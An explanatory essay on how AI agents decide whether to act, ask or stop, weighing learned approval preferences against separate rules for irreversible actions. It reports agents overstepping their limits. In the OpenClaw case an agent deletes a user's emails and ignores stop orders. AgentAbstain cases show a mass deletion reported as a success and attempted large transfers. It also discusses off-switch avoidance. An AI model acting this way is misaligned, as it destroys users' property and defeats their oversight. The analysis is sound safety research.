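# Whether preferences learned from routine approvals can guide an AI agent in rare, irreversible, high-stakes actions

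## How an AI agent decides whether to act, ask or stop

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents as autonomous programs with access to a user's computer, files and online services. Most of their actions are small, such as archiving a newsletter, renaming a file or running a test. Before each action, the agent has to decide whether to go ahead, check with the user or stop, and it can learn how to decide from the actions the user has approved or refused. It is an open question whether preferences learned from such small approvals can also guide a rare, high-stakes action that nobody can undo.

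An incident in February 2026 shows how a user can move an agent from small stakes to large ones. Summer Yue, director of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she tried it on a small "toy" email list and then released it on her whole inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that she "got overconfident" because the same workflow had gone well on the toy inbox for weeks. The agent began deleting messages in bulk from the real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's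 *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand.

Accounts differ on how many emails she lost. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) report hundreds, while a speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the entire inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, the agent only attempted to delete them.

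The reported cause was that the agent lost Yue's instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything the agent reads counts towards the limit, including emails. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail, a step known as compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the instruction disappeared in the process. She did not think this fully explained what happened, and wondered whether she had missed a "be proactive" instruction when she earlier deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files.

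The case is not evidence that preference learning fails, because in none of these accounts did the agent conclude from Yue's past approvals that it no longer needed to ask. Yue herself generalised from the track record when weeks of good behaviour with little to lose persuaded her to trust the agent with much more. An agent that learns from approvals draws the same kind of inference by calculation, which does not automatically make it sounder than hers.

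### Acting, escalating and halting

Agents commonly ask through a permission prompt. Anthropic documents a typical one for its coding agent, Claude Code. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command once, approve it and not be asked again about commands of the same form, approve it and switch to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the user's place, or refuse. Choosing not to be asked again about a command creates a rule that also covers later sessions in the same project. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the agent continues, taking the comment as the reason for the refusal. A refusal without a comment normally ends the agent's turn.

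The user's approval record is the history of these answers. At each step, the agent can act, escalate or halt. Escalating means putting the decision to a human and waiting for the answer, and halting means stopping without taking the action. Escalating takes up someone's time but allows the task to continue, while halting leaves it undone. Yue had told her agent to escalate every deletion, but it acted instead, and her attempts to halt it from her phone failed.

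*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of 156 short scenarios, separates two reasons for an agent to escalate a decision, a missing fact and missing permission. An agent lacks a fact when it doesn't know which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means. An agent may also know every fact and still need permission to delete a file permanently. A record of past approvals consists mostly of permissions and usually can't supply a missing fact.

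Whether an agent waits also depends on how the requirement to wait is enforced. In Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic warns that prompt instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. Yue's instruction was a chat message, so the condition was lost when compaction removed that message.

### Utility, and how a program infers it

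Utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for someone. Because actions have uncertain results, the sizes of these numbers matter, not only how they rank the outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. The losses below are utilities with the sign reversed.

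Users do not give their agents these numbers, so an agent has to estimate them from the user's behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the old argument for this approach: if a person's choices meet certain conditions of rationality, some utility function (or several together) reproduces them, so learning to predict the choices means learning that function or set of functions. One typical condition is that someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over water also picks tea over water. An inferred utility is an estimate, based on behaviour, of how good or bad outcomes are for the user.

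*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) applies the idea to approvals. A hidden function f gives each action and its context, x, a score f(x), and the user approves with probability Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, 1 means about 84%, and 2 means about 98%. Every yes or no shifts the estimate of f for that action and for similar ones, so permission to write a file in one folder counts as evidence about writing to a neighbouring folder. The software allows an action if its predicted chance of approval is above an upper cut-off, blocks it if the chance is below a lower cut-off, and asks the user in between. Ou calls f the user's risk tolerance, but it serves as an inferred utility.

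*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" choice is permanent and specific to one action, whereas learned preferences extend to similar actions and can fade with time. Extending preferences makes the method useful because the user answers fewer prompts, but it also raises the question of how far they should extend.

### The escalation threshold

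*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works out, for the simplest case, how sure an agent must be before it acts without asking. The agent has an action in mind and believes with probability p that it is right, meaning that the user would have chosen it. Asking imposes an interruption cost c on the user, and acting wrongly imposes a larger error cost L. Acting rightly imposes no cost.

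If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it escalates, the cost is c. It should therefore act only when

(1 − p)L < c.

Dividing by L gives 1 − p < c/L, and rearranging gives

p > 1 − c/L.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, the confidence below which the agent should ask.

If losses are measured in units of one interruption, then c = 1. A minor mistake, such as filing a newsletter in the wrong folder, might be a loss of 4, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An agent that is 80% sure should act, because its expected loss from acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. If a mistake is instead a loss of 100,000, the threshold rises to 0.99999. An agent that still uses the 0.75 threshold will act at 80% confidence, with an expected loss of 20,000, to avoid the loss of 1 from asking.

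An agent that knows L can avoid that mistake by using the formula to recalculate the threshold. The problem arises when the agent has learned a cut-off but not the costs that determine it, or when it can't estimate L well because the approval record contains nothing of that size. Ou's design is vulnerable to this problem because its cut-offs do not change with the stakes of each action. It therefore relies on the predicted chance of approval falling far enough for high-stakes actions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that both costs are known and fixed, but acknowledge that in practice either may be uncertain or depend on context.

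The confidence that a threshold of 0.99999 requires is also very hard to justify, since the threshold allows only one error in 100,000 actions. If the approval record were its only evidence, the agent would need roughly 300,000 similar actions without an error to be 95% sure that its error rate is that low. A user who answers ten prompts a day would take about 82 years to provide that many. An agent may have other grounds for confidence, such as an explicit instruction, but an error-free approval record of ordinary length is not enough to meet this threshold.

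The derivation leans on several assumptions, and most of them matter more as L grows.

One assumption is that p is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the actions to which the agent gives an 80% chance of being right turn out right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overestimates its chances by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. With L = 4, an overestimate of 0.001 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.749, which hardly matters. With L = 100,000, the threshold falls from 0.99999 to 0.99899, and an agent that acts at that point loses 101 on average to save 1. Their experiments show that language models misjudge their chances by much more than 0.001.

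Another assumption is that the human always answers correctly, so that the only loss from escalating is c. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for an agent that hands its task to a stronger language model, which is right with probability q. The expected loss from escalating is then c + (1 − q)L, and at the last step of the task, when there is no further computation to count, the threshold becomes q − c/L. If the helper is instead a person who is right 99% of the time, and c = 1, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.74 for L = 4. For L = 100,000 it drops from 0.99999 to 0.98999, and the expected loss from asking rises from 1 to 1,001, nearly all of it from the human's mistakes. At high stakes, then, c has little effect on the decision, which depends mostly on whether the agent or the human is more likely to be right. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that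 leads people to approve repeated requests without reading them, lowers q.

The interruption cost, c, also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides it into a fee for submitting the question, a fee when the human answers, and a charge for every period in which the task waits. The same question can hold up the task for seconds while the user is at the desk and for a whole night when the user is asleep. With L at 100,000 this variation changes little, since even a c of 50 leaves the threshold at 0.9995. With L at 4 it can determine whether the agent should ask, because a c above 4 is greater than the loss that asking would prevent.

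The same arithmetic covers halting, which the formula leaves out. Let h be what the user forgoes when the agent halts on an action that would have been right. The expected loss from halting is ph, so halting is better than asking when ph is less than c. An agent that is nearly certain of a refusal should therefore stop without asking, which is the purpose of the lower cut-off in Ou's scheme. If the agent cannot reach the user, it should act only if (1 − p)L is less than ph. For an errand worth 10 and a possible loss of 100,000, p must be above about 0.9999.

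### High stakes and irreversibility

L measures how bad a mistake is, not whether anyone can reverse it. A severe mistake may be reversible and a minor one irreversible, and such cases are more common than the usual examples suggest. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the harm itself.

Pochampally's scenarios include an agent told to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. It can move a generated thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Permanent deletion is irreversible, but the stakes are very low because the computer can make another thumbnail. A mistake can also be high-stakes but reversible. For example, an agent might book a $9,000 flight for the wrong week on a fare that the user can cancel without charge until the following evening. The user could lose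 $9,000 if the mistake isn't corrected, but canceling the booking in time takes only a few minutes.

A reversible action can also become irreversible without the agent doing anything more. If the user does not look at the flight booking until the weekend, it will be too late to undo, just as a file in the Trash can be recovered for only 30 days. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends partly on how soon someone is likely to notice it.

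Stakes and reversibility are difficult to separate, even for someone trying to. Pochampally wrote 24 matched pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ only in stakes or only in reversibility, but a later review found that 13 of the pairs also differed in something else, such as whether the task could succeed or whether money was lost for another reason.

Some practical guidance does treat them separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The handbook's examples of irreversible actions are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. But the refundable flight is a purchase that can be reversed, and people often call a file deleted when it is in the Trash and can still be recovered. A list of action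 types will therefore catch some harmless actions and miss any irreversible ones that nobody thought to include.

### Two questions and four positions

A utility inferred from routine approvals may no longer describe what the user wants when the stakes are far higher than in any of those approvals. A separate question is whether irreversible actions need their own rule, one that makes the agent ask or stop regardless of the inferred utility.

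Whether learned preferences carry over to rare, high-stakes actions is a separate question from whether irreversible actions need their own rule. Someone can believe that the preferences carry over well and still want the rule, because the user can correct a bad habit of filing newsletters by refusing later but cannot bring back a deleted database. Someone else can think they carry over badly and still reject the rule, because a prompt before every outgoing email would wear the user down and the rule would not prevent a ruinous mistake that happens to be reversible.

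There are four main positions on when an agent should act, ask or stop. Ou's proposal is that an agent should learn one set of preferences, use it at all stakes, and ask whenever its prediction is uncertain. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is that an agent should ask before any irreversible action, however confident it is. A third position is that users should be asked directly, and in advance, where their limits lie. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, but only 23.4% said the same of deletion, so limits differ between people and between kinds of action. The fourth position puts less weight on the user's preferences and has something other than the agent check each action before it runs, as the classifier does in Claude Code's auto mode.

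## The case for learning one set of preferences and using it at all stakes

People who hold this view think an agent needs only one estimate of what its user wants, and should use it in the same way whether it is archiving a newsletter or deleting a database. The agent compares the expected utility of acting, asking and halting, and chooses the option with the highest. This calculation itself produces caution, because a large L pushes the escalation threshold close to 1. An agent with little evidence about an action can't be that confident, so it asks.

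If the agent's estimate of the user's preferences is good, a separate rule for irreversible actions can only make things worse. The rule changes what the agent does only when it disagrees with the estimate, and the agent then does something that is worse for the user on average. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the user wants a generated thumbnail deleted, and a wrong deletion is as bad for the user as two interruptions. If the agent deletes 1,000 thumbnails without asking, it will make about 10 mistakes, which are as bad as 20 interruptions. A rule that requires a prompt before every permanent deletion would interrupt the user 1,000 times, and by the end the user has probably stopped reading the prompts.

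The argument is valid, but it assumes a good estimate of the user's utility. If the estimate is badly wrong about some kinds of action, a crude rule that overrides it for those actions could be an improvement. The view therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is for actions unlike the ones the user has approved.

### An early version in a calendar assistant

The idea is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's emails and offered to put appointments in the calendar. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then chose between doing nothing, asking the user and opening the calendar.

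If LookOut can't ask the user, it faces the same choice as an agent that can't reach its user, and it should act only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. If opening a wanted calendar window saves 3 units of effort and opening an unwanted one wastes 1, the program should open the window whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 25%. If an unwanted action caused a loss of 2,997 units instead, the same comparison would require a probability above 99.9%, without a separate rule about dangerous actions.

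Asking is usually worth less than a correct action and more than an unwanted one, so including it as an option produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Ou's scheme has the same three bands.

LookOut kept updating its probabilities by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar, but it did not learn its utilities from behaviour. The utilities, including how bad a mistake would be, came from the designers' defaults or from the user, who could set them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also let the utilities vary with the situation, since an unwanted window bothers someone more when they are concentrating on another task.

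### How Ou's system learns from approvals

Ou's system tries to infer more from the user's behaviour. At each step it receives a proposed action (a tool, its arguments and the file or other resource it would affect) and the context, which includes the project's state, the task description and the session history. The normal curve Φ turns a hidden score, f, into a chance of approval. Ou interprets each answer as a noisy comparison in which the user approves if the action's score is above their private limit of acceptable risk.

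Since nobody can observe f, the system starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over the functions f might be. Before the user answers anything, every action has a middling estimated score with a wide margin of uncertainty. Approving an action raises its estimate and narrows its margin, and does the same to a lesser degree for similar actions.

Ou measures how similar two situations are by multiplying three formulas called kernels, one each for the action, the context and the time. Two actions count as similar if they use the same tool, have overlapping arguments and belong to the same reversibility class. Because the kernels are multiplied, a low value for any of them means that an approval in one situation is weak evidence about the other. The time kernel shrinks exponentially, so old answers gradually lose their influence and the estimate can follow a user who becomes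 more relaxed or more careful.

Supporters of this view can reply that irreversible actions don't need a separate rule, because the estimate already uses each action's reversibility class to limit how much approval of a reversible action affects predictions about irreversible ones. This protection is only partial. Permanently deleting a temporary file and permanently deleting a customer database can involve the same tool and the same reversibility class, so only the target and the context distinguish them. How much an approval of one affects the estimate for the other depends on the designer's choice of kernel, at least until the user has answered some questions about databases.

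To make a prediction, the system combines its best estimate of the score, μ, with its uncertainty about that estimate, σ (the standard deviation):

predicted chance of approval ≈ Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)).

For an action with a best estimate of 2, the predicted chance of approval is about 98% with no uncertainty, 92% with σ = 1, and 74% with σ = 3. If the upper cut-off were 90%, the system would allow the action in the first two cases and ask in the third. The best estimate is the same in all three, so the wider uncertainty alone would make the system ask, without a special rule.

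A tool with no history keeps its starting estimate, which falls in the range where the system asks the user. This fail-safe default, as Ou calls it, protects the user well when a rare, dangerous action uses an unfamiliar tool, but many such actions use familiar ones. A user may have approved a delete command hundreds of times for build folders, and the same command can delete a home directory.

### What the simulation tested

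Ou tested the system on a simulated user, with 18 tools, seven kinds of task and eight levels of resource sensitivity. The simulated user came to trust the agent over time, then abruptly changed at decision 750. It also vetoed irreversible, sensitive actions when trust was low. The learning system received each action's reversibility and sensitivity but not the veto rule or the level of trust, so it had to infer their effects from the user's answers.

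Each of the six runs had 1,500 decisions. The system learned from the first 560, and Ou used the next 490 to set the two cut-offs. During those 490, the system decided 68% of actions without asking, and 97.3% of those automatic decisions were correct. Its false-allow rate, which measures actions that it allowed and should not have, was 2.4%. In the last 450, with the cut-offs fixed, it decided 64% of actions by itself and got 99.7% of them right. A version that learned about each tool separately was right only about 70% of the time, so most of the benefit came from extending approvals to similar actions. Over the last two phases, the user answered 508 prompts instead of 940.

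These are good results for routine work, but the error rates count all mistakes equally, which is a problem for high-stakes work. If the 2.4% is a share of the automatic decisions, it amounts to about eight wrongly allowed actions per run. The rate would be the same whether all eight were misplaced files or one of them was a destroyed database. The simulated veto covers exactly the kind of action at issue here, but Ou pools its results with the rest.

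The escalation threshold shows roughly when such accuracy is enough. Acting without asking is worthwhile only if L, the loss from a mistake, is below c/(1 − p), where c is the burden of one interruption and p is the probability that the agent is right. An agent that is right 97.3% of the time breaks even when a mistake is as bad as 37 interruptions, and one that is right 99.7% of the time breaks even at 333. These limits cover a great deal of office work but are far below a loss equal to 100,000 interruptions.

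Ou also tested whether learning transfers to an action the system had never asked about, writing a file to a test directory. The system made the right decision 98.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the version without similarity. This shows that the kernel works, but the new action closely resembled ones the user had already judged, such as writing a file to the source directory. A harder test would train the system only on low-stakes, reversible actions and then score it on high-stakes, irreversible ones.

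Contrary to Ou's expectation, asking only where the system is uncertain was not a more efficient way to learn than asking at random. With the same number of questions, it reached 76.5% accuracy on borderline decisions, compared with 78.4% for random questions. The differences were small and noisy, but random questions did at least as well even when the simulated user never changed. Ou's explanation is that once the system becomes confident about some group of actions, it stops asking about them, so its estimate never gets corrected. If the user's tolerance for those actions drops, the system cannot detect it. Ou still considers the middle band a sound rule for when to get permission, and leaves a better rule for choosing informative questions to later work.

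The simulation also can't show whether people behave like the simulated user, which Ou built to follow the same model of approval that the system assumes. Checking this would take a long record of one person's approvals and refusals, and Ou found no public dataset of that kind. The closest, R-Judge, contains human judgements of whether agents' actions were safe, but it has only one verdict per record and doesn't track any one supervisor over time.

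Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question with real people in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They gave 205 participants scenarios in which an assistant might share their personal data, and trained a system to predict each participant's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. The predictions were correct 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when the system made only high-confidence predictions. Without any history for the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and answers to one to four queries improved on that by 10.8%.

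This supports the idea that a short approval record contains useful information. Sharing data is also more like an irreversible action than writing a file is, since nobody can take back data once a third party has it. But the participants responded to hypothetical situations and had nothing to lose, and Wu and colleagues note that participants often granted too much or too little permission. By the same calculation as before, 94.4% accuracy justifies acting without asking only when a mistake is less than about 18 times as bad as an interruption.

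### Why an unsure agent gains by asking

The theoretical support for this view comes from a model of a robot with an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much the action it is considering is worth to her. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. For a software agent, these options correspond to acting, halting and escalating.

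Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that an action is worth 10 to the user and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and halting is worth 0. If the agent asks a user who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking is therefore worth 5 more than acting, which is the expected damage that the user's refusal prevents.

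Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the user is rational, in the sense that she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, asking is never worse than the best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The agent's uncertainty about what the user wants therefore gives it a reason to defer, even without an instruction to do so. Their basic game leaves out the burden of interrupting the user, c, so in practice the agent should ask when the gain from asking is greater than c.

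The gain shrinks when the user makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error. There, the gain from asking instead of acting is the expected damage that the user's refusals prevent minus the expected benefit lost when the user refuses good actions. In the example, if the user refuses 80% of bad actions and approves 95% of good ones, the gain is 0.8 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 3.55. If the user has severe approval fatigue and approves everything, the gain is zero.

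Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model an imperfect human who makes most of her mistakes in unimportant cases. The worse an action would be, the less likely she is to allow it by accident. That assumption makes asking look especially valuable at high stakes, which suits this view. But the assumption holds only if the user notices the stakes, and someone who approves requests without reading them is as likely to approve deleting a database as deleting a draft.

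It also matters whether the user knows what the agent knows. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human knows exactly how much the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the best policy sometimes has the agent avoid being switched off even when the human is perfectly rational. Allowing limited communication can make the agent defer less. An approval prompt is a very limited form of communication, since it shows a description and a command to a user who has not read the files that led the agent to propose the command.

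### When routine approvals make the agent confident too soon

The gain from asking also shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose that the user always judges correctly, that each interruption subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, and that the agent's belief about an action's value is a bell curve centred on 100. If the standard deviation is 100, asking is worth about 8.3 more than acting, before subtracting the interruption, so the agent should ask. If the standard deviation is 50, the gain is only 0.42, about 20 times smaller and less than the interruption subtracts, so the agent should act.

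For routine actions, the user wants the agent to learn from approvals. Each approval is evidence that actions of that kind are fine, and after enough of them the agent should stop asking for permission.

Suppose the next action looks like the others but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying something worth 100,000. If the user would notice this and refuse, asking first prevents an expected loss of 100, so it is worth about 100 instead of 0.42. But the agent's bell curve puts almost no probability on losses that large, and the approval record gives it no reason to assign more. It therefore acts without asking, even though it calculates expected utility correctly.

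The proof gives no protection when an agent has wrongly ruled out a disaster. It shows that asking is worthwhile given what the agent believes, and this agent believes there is little to ask about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is of little use. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Making an agent more unsure about everything would bring back the prompts that learning was meant to remove.

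Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, bring this closer to Ou's system. Their agent learns what the human wants from a set of choices, using a Gaussian process and the same normal curve, before it decides whether to defer. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an agent that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the human. Agents that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and the three methods of calculating it gave similar results. When asking carries a penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

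Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid methods that provide no measure of uncertainty. Ou's system provides one, but an agent can still underestimate its uncertainty, and whether it does depends heavily on its prior, the assumptions it starts with. The model used by Benavoli and colleagues assumes that the agent's prior correctly describes how human preferences vary, which they say is unlikely in real applications. Thousands of routine approvals will outweigh the prior for routine actions, but for a kind of disaster that has never come up, the agent has little else to go on. Benavoli and colleagues suggest looking for priors that favour deferring, particularly where the stakes are high. For example, an agent could assume that any deletion has a small chance of being disastrous until it has evidence about the particular target. That would fit within this view, since the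 agent would still use one set of preferences and one calculation.

### Whether language models weigh the costs

In most agents today, a language model rather than a Gaussian process decides whether to go ahead, and it is not obvious that the model weighs the consequences at all. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight models from four families, using records of real human decisions, such as whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model predicted the person's decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt usually included a statistic, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. This let the researchers control how confident the model should be.

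Each model had an implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, which would be right if a mistake were about twice as bad as asking a question. Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%, which would be right if a mistake were about 12 times as bad. Two other models escalated so often that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. Nobody had told the models how bad mistakes or questions were, so these ratios were a property of each model. Model size didn't predict the thresholds. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

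The models also misjudged their own accuracy when they didn't have the statistic. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average and was right 78% of the time, but it was underconfident by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overconfident by up to 27 on some decisions about toxic comments.

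DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the correct threshold for acting a 75% chance of being right. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected loss.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
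| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it also reasoned at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the costs alone and 22 with more reasoning, but still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model then made the right choice almost 100% of the time, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. When they removed the accuracy statistic from the prompt, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it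 was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training and the tests used the same six cost ratios, from 2 to 50, so they don't show what happens at a ratio of 100,000. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the results extend that far. Moon trained a small open model to answer questions only when its chance of being right was above a threshold stated in the prompt, and the model did not consistently follow thresholds that were missing from the training data. This task was harder because the model had to judge its own chances instead of reading them from the prompt, but an agent at work usually has to do that too.

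Moon also tested 12 versions of small open models without this training. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then had almost no effect, so how often the models declined depended on the wording of the offer and barely on the threshold. An evaluation that counted only how often they declined would have made them look very careful.

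Larger and newer models do better on some of this, but not reliably. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini scored higher once penalties were included, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. It declined more often and so avoided more of the heavily penalized mistakes. Longer reasoning made models more accurate but also led them to answer more questions they should have declined. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so the scores partly measure whether a model can identify such questions, as well as whether it takes the stakes into account.

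### Supplying L instead of inferring it

These experiments support giving the agent L instead of having it infer L from approvals. The fine-tuned Qwen model chose well when it had both the accuracy and the cost ratio, but badly when it had to invent one of them. An agent that has to guess L is likely to have the same problem, and at high stakes its guess can be off by a factor of thousands.

L is also hard to estimate from approvals. In Ou's model, an action with a score of −4 has a 0.003% chance of approval, and one with a score of −40 has practically none. The user refuses both, so the record looks the same. Benavoli and colleagues make the related point that noise-free choices show how a person ranks options but not how much more they prefer one to another. A record can therefore show that the user doesn't want to lose a draft or a database without showing that the database matters 10,000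 times more.

This approach also lets the designer change L without retraining anything. For this reason, Shaikh recommends keeping the learned estimate of success separate from the costs. When prices or circumstances change, the designer only has to recalculate the thresholds, and the estimate remains a number that people can inspect. The comparison with the threshold can also happen outside the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalties for mistakes rose, even when told to use their confidence to decide. Applying the optimal rule to the models' reported confidence could improve their results on a set of very hard questions.

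If a person or an organisation has to specify L, meaning how bad a serious mistake would be, the agent no longer learns all of its preferences from approvals. Supporters can accept this, as Horvitz did in 1999, and still reject a separate rule for irreversible actions. An irreversible action would have a large L only when the loss is large, so the agent could delete thumbnails freely but ask before deleting databases. The agent would still have to guess L for actions that nobody thought to list.

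A correct L also makes errors in p more harmful. Shaikh studies an agent that escalates to a stronger model, not to a person, and proves that the extra loss from using an imperfect estimate is at most L times its average error, if the threshold is set where acting and asking have equal expected loss. If the estimate of p is off by 0.05 on average, the extra loss is at most equivalent to 0.2 interruptions for L = 4 and 5,000 for L = 100,000. When Shaikh made 30% of the cases that were going to fail look like successes in a simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help in 37% of cases instead of 47%.

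## The case for a separate rule for irreversible actions

The main argument for a separate rule also rests on Shaikh's bound, which says that the extra loss from a poor estimate is at most L times the average error in p. An error in p does the most harm when L is largest, and an approval record contains the least evidence about the rare actions with the largest L. People who favour a separate rule conclude that an agent should ask or halt before any irreversible action, whatever it has inferred about the user's preferences.

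Irreversibility also removes the usual way of fixing a bad estimate of what the user wants, because refusing the next request can't undo the action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that irreversible mistakes differ from others in kind and not only in severity, because an early irreversible step in a long task limits which corrections are possible later. The argument is convincing for the loss of a database that later steps depend on, but much less so for the loss of a thumbnail.

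The rule can also place little burden on the user. Suppose an agent permanently deletes something 500 times a year and has to ask each time. With c = 1, the prompts impose a total burden of 500 a year, so the rule breaks even if it prevents one loss of 100,000 every 200 years. This assumes that the user reads the prompts. If the agent deletes only files of little value, such as thumbnails, the burden outweighs the benefit.

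Without a separate rule for irreversible actions, models do not always stop before taking them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes how Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking, then reported success. Three other models attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account held too little money. These individual cases don't show how often such failures happen. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval at checkpoints "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

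### Asking before every irreversible action

The simplest version is the "or" rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The agent asks if

p < τ, or the action is on the list of irreversible actions, or its cost is above B,

where p is the agent's confidence that the action will succeed, τ is a fixed threshold and B is the most it may spend without approval. Since any one condition is enough, no amount of confidence lets the agent skip the prompt for a listed action. In terms of the escalation threshold, 1 − c/L, listing an action has the same effect as making L infinite.

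The handbook's sample program applies the idea to whole tools. Each tool has an approval setting that is off by default. A per-tool setting is coarse, because the same command-line tool can list files or erase a disk. And if a developer marks a tool as needing approval but never connects the function that contacts a person, the program runs the tool without approval or any warning.

A rule that should hold whatever the model estimates probably has to be enforced outside the model. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examined three model architectures and found that the internal variables with strong control over a model's stated safety judgements had only weak control over which action it preferred. A model can therefore represent a safety constraint that does not determine its actions. *LazyAgent* (2026) puts a barrier in the surrounding software that blocks every irreversible action until it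 is authorised. In one test, an agent could prepare up to four responses to an incident, each ending in an irreversible order. Under each scheduling policy, exactly one order went through. When the researchers refused authorisation, none did, but the policies that had prepared all four responses had used 81 units of effort instead of 21.

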